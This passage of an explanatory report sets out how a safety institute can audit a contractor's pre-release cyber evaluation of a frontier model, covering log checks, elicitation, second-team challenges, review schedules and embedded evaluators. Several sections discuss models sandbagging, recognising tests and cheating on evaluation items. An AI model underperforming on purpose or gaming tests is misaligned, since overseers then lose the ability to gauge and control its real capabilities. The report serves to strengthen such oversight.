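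| Deliberate underperformance | Results by difficulty, the model's reasoning, and any results after further training | The model fails easy items and solves hard ones |
| Recognition of the test | Transcripts in which the model mentions a test, and their success rate | Those runs fail much more often than the others |

Nobody else has scores for a set of 40 private items, so the contractor's results on them can't be compared with anyone else's. The contractor can instead run an older public model on a public benchmark, using its own scaffold. If it gets 20% where others got 45%, the scaffold is probably the cause, provided the token limits and the number of attempts were similar.

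A contractor that says it used high reasoning effort should have to show results for other levels too, because more effort doesn't always help. With the Standard harness, for example, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, includes an example of a detailed disclosure of elicitation methods. In the example, the evaluators generated five answers to each question and kept the best. They retried low-scoring questions up to three more times with different wording, and consulted outside experts for 40 hours. A reader can tell from this that the score isn't comparable with an average over five attempts. If the details are too sensitive to publish, the standard calls for a third party to vouch for the quality of the elicitation.

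### Models that do badly on purpose

Better prompts and tools may not help much if a model is sandbagging.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Fine-tuning, or further training on a set of examples, worked best. But the researchers knew what was hidden because they had hidden it themselves, while the analyst in the invented case doesn't know whether anything is hidden.

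A contractor that reaches an unreleased model only through the developer's servers usually can't fine-tune it, but the institute can ask the developer to fine-tune it on a few dozen solved cyber items that aren't among the 40. If the success rate then rises from 30% to 60%, the model probably had much of the skill already, because a few dozen examples are unlikely to teach it to break into servers. But the examples could also have taught it to use the tools properly, which would suggest an ordinary weakness in the scaffold.

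Patterns in the results are weaker evidence. AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, so on a 40-item test it is not unusual for a new model to fail four items that its predecessor solved. A model that fails most of the easy items but solves several of the hardest deserves a closer look, starting with its reasoning if the developer provides it.

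The institute can also run the same items with two sets of instructions, one of which mentions that a high score may delay the model's release. A large drop in the score with that version would be alarming, but a small one could be due to chance, as in a small re-run. Even if the score doesn't drop, the model might have underperformed on both versions because it recognised them as tests. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report any signs that the model recognised a test alongside the score, and discuss how this may have affected the result.

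### A challenge by a second team

The institute can give a second team a fixed budget to try to get the model to solve items it failed in the contractor's tests. It may learn more from this than from days of debate about whether the scaffold is good enough. No institute is known to test its contractors this way.

In the invented case, suppose the model solved 12 items on all five attempts and never solved the other 28. The challenge could go like this:

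1. The institute draws ten of the 28 failed items at random and confirms that each has a working solution.
2. Two engineers who don't work for the contractor get three days and $3,000 for model use. They receive the contractor's code and logs, but not the solutions.
3. They use four of the ten items to try out changes, such as a higher token limit, another prompt or a scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning.
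4. They settle on one set-up and run each of the other six items five times.
5. The institute runs the contractor's set-up on the same six items, also five times each.

The last step guards against mistaking luck for improvement. If the model has a 10% chance of solving an item on each attempt, it will fail all five of the contractor's attempts 59% of the time. A second team making another 20 attempts with the same scaffold would have an 88% chance of at least one success, which would look like an improvement even though the team had only tried more often. *The Capability Frontier* similarly warns that taking the best of several noisy runs overestimates what models can do.

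Suppose the new set-up solves two of the six items, succeeding on four attempts at each, and the contractor's set-up solves none. Adding those eight successes to the original 60 raises the rate to 34%, with 22 failed items still to be retried. If the new set-up did equally well on all 28 failed items, the rate would be nearly 50%. Six items are too few for a reliable estimate, so the institute should run the new set-up on all 40 before deciding whether the model has passed the 40% mark. It should also read the logs of the new successes, because a team paid to beat a score may have found a shortcut.

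Suppose the team solves none of the ten items. The contractor is then unlikely to have missed something obvious, but it could still have substantially underestimated the model. If the team could have solved six of the 28 failed items, a random draw of ten would have missed all six about 5% of the time. With five such items, the chance would be about 9%, which is too high to rule that case out. If the model could solve those five every time, its true rate would be 42.5%, and the institute would have advised a delay.

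If a second team fails to improve on the contractor's result, the strength of that evidence also depends on the team's skill. The institute can test the team beforehand by giving it an older model with a scaffold that the institute has deliberately weakened, for example by discarding the model's reasoning. If the engineers don't find the fault within a day, their failure to improve on the contractor's result is weak evidence that the contractor got the model's best performance.

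### Deciding when to stop

Critics of these reviews can object that elicitation has no end. Someone can always try another prompt, a larger budget or a better scaffold, and users will keep trying for years after the release. If contractors are judged by whether they could have tried more, all of them have done too little, and an institute could reject any result it didn't like.

One option is to agree on a stopping rule. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that evaluators keep adjusting prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds on a set of development items until they see no more "spurious failures" (those that have little to do with the model's skill, such as a crash caused by a faulty tool) and further work brings little improvement. The rule is useful, but a team may stop making progress because it has run out of ideas. For example, someone who spent weeks refining the prompt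 for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 might have stopped without suspecting that the software was deleting the model's reasoning.

A better reply is to fix the level of effort in advance, disclose it and match it to a particular attacker. AISI uses elicitation experiments this way because malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. If the institute is worried about a small criminal group, it might assume two competent programmers, a month of work, publicly available scaffolds and $20,000 for model use. A contractor that spent one week and $500 would fall well short of that, however good its engineers were.

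Developers don't always explain how their testing methods relate to those of attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this criterion. The developer had listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools among its methods, but hadn't shown that they matched what likely attackers would try.

Matching has its own weakness, because nobody knows exactly what a criminal group can do, and a contractor that wants to save money will prefer to assume a less capable one. The institute should therefore define the attacker itself, before the contractor quotes a price. This definition also goes out of date. AISI expects abilities that are now too expensive to use to become affordable as token prices fall, so an attacker with $20,000 will be able to buy more attempts next year than today.

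On balance, the objection defeats any claim that a model can't do something, but the contractor can still report what a stated amount of effort achieved. In the invented case, it could report that two engineers with a month and $20,000 got the model to succeed in 30% of runs, using 2.5 million tokens per run. The institute can compare those resources with what the attackers it has in mind would have, and set a date for testing the model again.

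## Fitting the review into a pre-deployment window

One person doing all these checks would need far more than ten working days. The log audit takes about a day, a second team's attempt to beat the contractor's score takes three days, and tracing a single disagreement may take another day. Reading transcripts takes longest. 200 transcripts would take about 67 hours even for a specialist who has each item's solution at hand and so might need only 20 minutes per transcript, instead of the half hour assumed so far.

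The institute has little control over how much time it gets. The pre-deployment window runs from when an evaluator first gets access to a model until the model is released, and the developer decides both dates. The contractor's testing takes the first part of the window.

### How long evaluators have had

Evaluators and developers publish the date of a report more often than how many days of access the evaluators had. Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours is one of the few figures available. At the other extreme, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers a series of GPT-4o snapshots from early March to late June 2024. Testing began about two months before the model's launch in May and continued after it.

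More recent cases mostly concern AISI. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI's later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the same model and its successor. But AISI had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to let US authorities test their newest models before sharing them with AISI. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro.

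| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Access before release | Evaluator's public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Over 100 testers | About two months, with changing versions | None of their own; OpenAI summarised the work |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 22 October 2024 | UK and US institutes | Yes | 28 days after release |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | UK and US institutes | Yes | 13 days after release |
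| Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | AISI | None | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | AISI | Yes | 25 days after release, and another after 89 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September 2026 | AISI | Reportedly none | None before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | Yes, to a pre-release version | About two weeks after release |

An institute's advice can arrive on time even if its public report comes late. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the British prime minister saw the findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before AISI published them. An institute can also brief a developer in private. The ten days in the invented case end with that private advice, and the public report can follow.

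Evaluators may also have to test a model that is still changing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Testing an early checkpoint is useful for finding broken tools, but the scores are for a version that won't be released.

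If Politico described the White House request accurately, an institute outside the US could end up paying an American contractor to test a model that the institute itself isn't allowed to use before release. The institute could audit the logs and read the transcripts, but it couldn't re-run any tests until the model was released.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (AISI, October 2024) estimates how long AISI's tests take. Light automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting. Tests with hand-made elicitation and some expert probing took one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests took several weeks. AISI ran the slower tests when the quick ones gave a worrying result. It called these tiers a work in progress, and the figures are two years old, but they suggest that checking and writing up can take as long as the testing.

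### Staff, money and machine time

Extra days for review help little without enough staff to use them. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, though that figure is old, and the AI Office's safety unit is only slightly larger. Organisations can raise money faster than they can hire specialists. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but it still has to find and train staff.

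Two METR projects show how much the time spent on a review can vary. The three outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI had only two days on site at first, and six in total after two further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is 18 person-days. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which comes to nearly 140 person-days.

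Long agent runs now cost little but take many hours. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

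The invented items probably take less time than that median. If they took as long, a re-run of 100 attempts would cost roughly $17,000 and take more than six days of continuous running with ten attempts at a time, or 30 hours with 50 at a time. The institute should therefore check how many sandboxes its own machines can run in parallel before it promises a re-run.

The developer's rate limit, a cap on how many tokens a key can use per minute, can be a tighter constraint. With a cap of 500,000 tokens a minute, the 100 attempts would take about eight hours if each used the full 2.5 million tokens the contractor allows. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, they would take a week. An institute that wants to try higher token limits needs the developer to agree in writing to a higher cap before the ten days begin.

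### Before the model arrives

Before anyone has access to the model, the institute can accept the code, check the scorers against known solutions and measure the scanners' errors on old transcripts without using up the pre-deployment window.

The institute can also rehearse the review. The contractor runs an older public model on the 40 items, preferably one from the same developer so that no other company sees them. Before the contractor delivers the logs as it would for the real test, someone plants a few faults, such as a missing run, a lowered time limit and a transcript in which the model cheats. The institute then times its review of the delivery. If the readers miss the planted cheating, it can improve their instructions. If they need 35 minutes per transcript, reading 60 successes will take 35 hours instead of 20, and the institute still has time to find another reader.

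Getting permission can take longer than any test. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends to work inside the company, and an institute could face a similar condition. The institute should submit names early, including a substitute for each specialist. It should also decide where to store its access key for the model. Attackers stole one of METR's keys in 2026, though that key only gave access to public models.

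The team can also write most of the report in advance, leaving gaps for the numbers. This forces everyone to agree on which results would lead to which advice before anyone has seen the scores.

### While the contractor is testing

Suppose the contractor needs five days for its 200 runs. If its logs go straight to a storage folder that the institute controls, the institute can run its scanners every night, and a specialist can read the flagged transcripts the next morning. If a server fails to start on the first day, the contractor hears about it on the second and can repeat the affected runs under the agreed rules. If the institute instead waits for the finished report, it won't find the fault until the first day of its own ten-day review, and the contractor may have lost access to the model by then.

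An institute that watches a test in progress and expects the model to be dangerous might also be tempted to query every failure and let the successes pass. The contractor would then fix only the faults that lower the score. The institute should report every fault it finds, whether it raises or lowers the score, and both sides should keep a record of those reports.

The most important re-runs can start before the contractor has delivered all the logs. If the model solves a very hard item in an odd-looking way on the second day, an engineer can re-run that item the same afternoon. Only the random selection has to wait until the contractor has delivered everything.

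If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the old runs still have some value. The contractor can rerun ten items on the new version, five times each, and compare the results with the old ones item by item. Fifty runs will reveal only a large change, so the report should still state which version produced each result.

### A ten-day schedule

The schedule below is a suggestion for the invented case, and no institute is known to use it. It assumes an analyst, an engineer and two cleared specialists, who can each read for six hours a day. It also assumes that each run takes two hours and that ten can go at once, so re-running 20 items five times takes about 20 hours.

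| Day | Analyst | Specialists | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the 200 runs with the agreed list and the gateway's record | Read runs that the scanners flagged during testing | Confirms the model version and tries three items |
| 2 | Recomputes and re-scores | Start on the 60 successes | Starts the re-run of 15 random items |
| 3 | Checks token use and picks five suspicious items | Finish the successes | Re-runs the suspicious items and reads the scaffold's code |
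| 4–5 | Compares the re-run with the contractor's results | Read 45 of the 140 failures, some flagged and some random | Prepares the code for a second team |
| 6–8 | Traces the largest disagreement with the contractor | Read the new successes for cheating | Supports the second team, which tries to solve failed items |
| 9 | Sends the facts to the contractor and the developer for correction | Check the wording of the findings | Stops all new runs |
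| 10 | Delivers the advice | | |

The specialists read 105 of the contractor's transcripts, which takes 35 hours, or about three full days for the two of them. The schedule allows more time because some transcripts will lead to disagreement. Day 9 is easy to cut when the work runs late, but the institute should protect it. Without it, the contractor would first see its faults listed in the final report, even though it may be able to explain one of them in a sentence.

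If the institute has only five days, it should drop the second team first, and probably the random re-run too. The re-run mainly tests whether the contractor reported its runs fairly, which the gateway's record already partly shows. The institute would ask for extra safeguards at 30% anyway, but its advice could still change if a better set-up would take the model past the 40% mark for a delay.

So the engineer can use the machine time on elicitation instead. If the model never solved 28 of the items, she runs each of those once with a limit of five million tokens rather than 2.5 million. Any success after 2.5 million tokens could not have happened under the contractor's limit, so she doesn't need a second set of runs for comparison. Four or five such successes would be a strong reason to ask for more time.

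Two days is too short for new runs. If the 60 successes are five on each of 12 items, the specialists can read two per item and still cover every item the model solved.

| Check | Ten days | Five days | Two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute and re-score | All 200 runs | All 200 runs | All 200 runs |
| Read successes | All 60 | All 60 | 24 |
| Read failures | 45, flagged and random | 15 flagged | 8 flagged |
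| Reading time | 35 hours | 25 hours | 11 hours |
| Re-run | 20 items, five times each | 5 suspicious items, five times each | None |
| Elicitation | Settings, token use and a second team | Settings, token use and 28 runs with a higher limit | Settings and token use |

### Labelling what the institute checked

An official who reads "30%, verified by the institute" can't tell which of these reviews took place. Four separate labels would be more informative:

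| Label | When the institute may use it | What it should state alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | It derived the figure itself from the logs | How many runs, whose scorer, and whether it had a record the contractor didn't write |
| Transcript-reviewed | People, not only scanners, read the runs | How many successes and failures they read, how they chose them, and whether they saw the model's reasoning |
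| Re-run | It ran the items itself on the same version of the model | How many items and attempts, how it chose them, and the new result |
| Elicitation-reviewed | Somebody outside the contractor examined the set-up or tried to beat it | The people, days, money and tokens used |

After the five-day review, the entry for the main finding might read: "The success rate was 30% (60 of 200 runs). Reviewers recomputed it from all runs and read the transcripts of all 60 successes and 15 flagged failures. They re-ran five items, chosen because they looked suspicious. To check elicitation, they examined the settings and tried 28 failed items once with twice the tokens."

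Each finding needs its own labels, because the checks cover some findings more thoroughly than others. The same report might state that the model can't attack a certain type of industrial controller. That claim depends entirely on failed runs, and the specialists may have read none of the failed runs on controllers.

Evaluators have begun to publish similar details about their access. Transluce plans to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. An institute that has to withhold transcripts could publish a similar list for its contractor's results.

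### After the release

Once the advice is out, the institute can finish the audit. In the invented case, the specialists still have 95 failures to read, which takes about 32 hours, and the engineer can re-run the other 20 items. If the success rate changes, the institute should publish the old and new figures, the reason for the change, and whether its advice would have been different.

To continue its review after the release, the institute needs to keep its access to the version it tested. AISI had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off for Zero Energy, and OpenAI says it released the model with stricter protections. If an institute could use only the public version, the model would refuse tasks it had completed for the contractor. The developer's promise to keep the tested version running should therefore cover perhaps a month after the release as well as the ten days.

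A late review can still change a conclusion. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and on 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. By then, more than three months after mid-July, the warning had lost much of its use for those models, though it can still affect how Anthropic judges the next ones.

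### More time, permanent access or later checks

People who think the present windows are too short disagree about the remedy. One proposal is a legal minimum, for example six weeks of access to the final version of every leading model. This would leave time for a second team, long runs and repairs. It would also stop a developer from shortening the window when a rival is about to release something.

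Giving the institute six weeks with each final version would delay releases considerably. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart, so the review would take up more than half of that interval. Customers would have to wait, including security teams that want to use the new model to find flaws before attackers do. The developer could save time by handing over a nearly finished version early, but the institute would then be testing a model that may still change. A British law would also be hard to enforce if the US government asked American companies to hold their models back.

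Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a longer window before release may not cover the most dangerous period either. Companies use new models internally long before they sell them, and a model could do serious damage there. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and rules, which nobody can test through API access alone. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers, with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the idea, but the Hugging Face attack did start during development.

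Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Anthropic has gone further so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, although it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

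OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ a good deal:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that undermine their developer's control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
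- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Transluce gets six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It may not publish results on internal-only models. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says openly that this isn't comparable to employee-level access.
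- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's description of its terms supports that conclusion.

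METR's study at Anthropic began before these pledges and is separate from them, as an Anthropic co-founder explained in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It still gives an idea of what inside access produces. METR saw scores of unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore learn much more than they would from a test run through an API key, but can verify much less of what they read.

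Embedding also takes scarce evaluators away from other work. Apollo's pilot uses 24 person-months on one developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the companies were discussing a rule against evaluators working at two developers at once. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but shrink the pool of people an institute can hire as contractors and second teams. None of the organisations named so far is a government institute, and the published terms don't oblige them to help one. An institute could gain a lot from a small addition to those terms, such as letting an embedded evaluator confirm which version of the model the contractor tested.

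Checking only after release doesn't delay the developer, and it lets the institute work on a model that no longer changes. But the public bears the risk until the check is finished. If the check finds something serious, the developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files people have already downloaded.

For an institute that relies on contractors, a longer window for every model seems hard to justify, because the rehearsal and the daily scans free up several days without delaying anyone. A conditional extension would be better, with the developer agreeing in advance to give the institute another ten working days if specified problems arise. In the invented case, the extension might apply if a second team solves two or more of its six test items, if nobody can explain a gap in the re-run by day 8, or if calls in the gateway's record are missing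 from the logs. The triggers need numbers, because on day 8 the developer will want to release the model and the institute may want more time regardless of what it has found.
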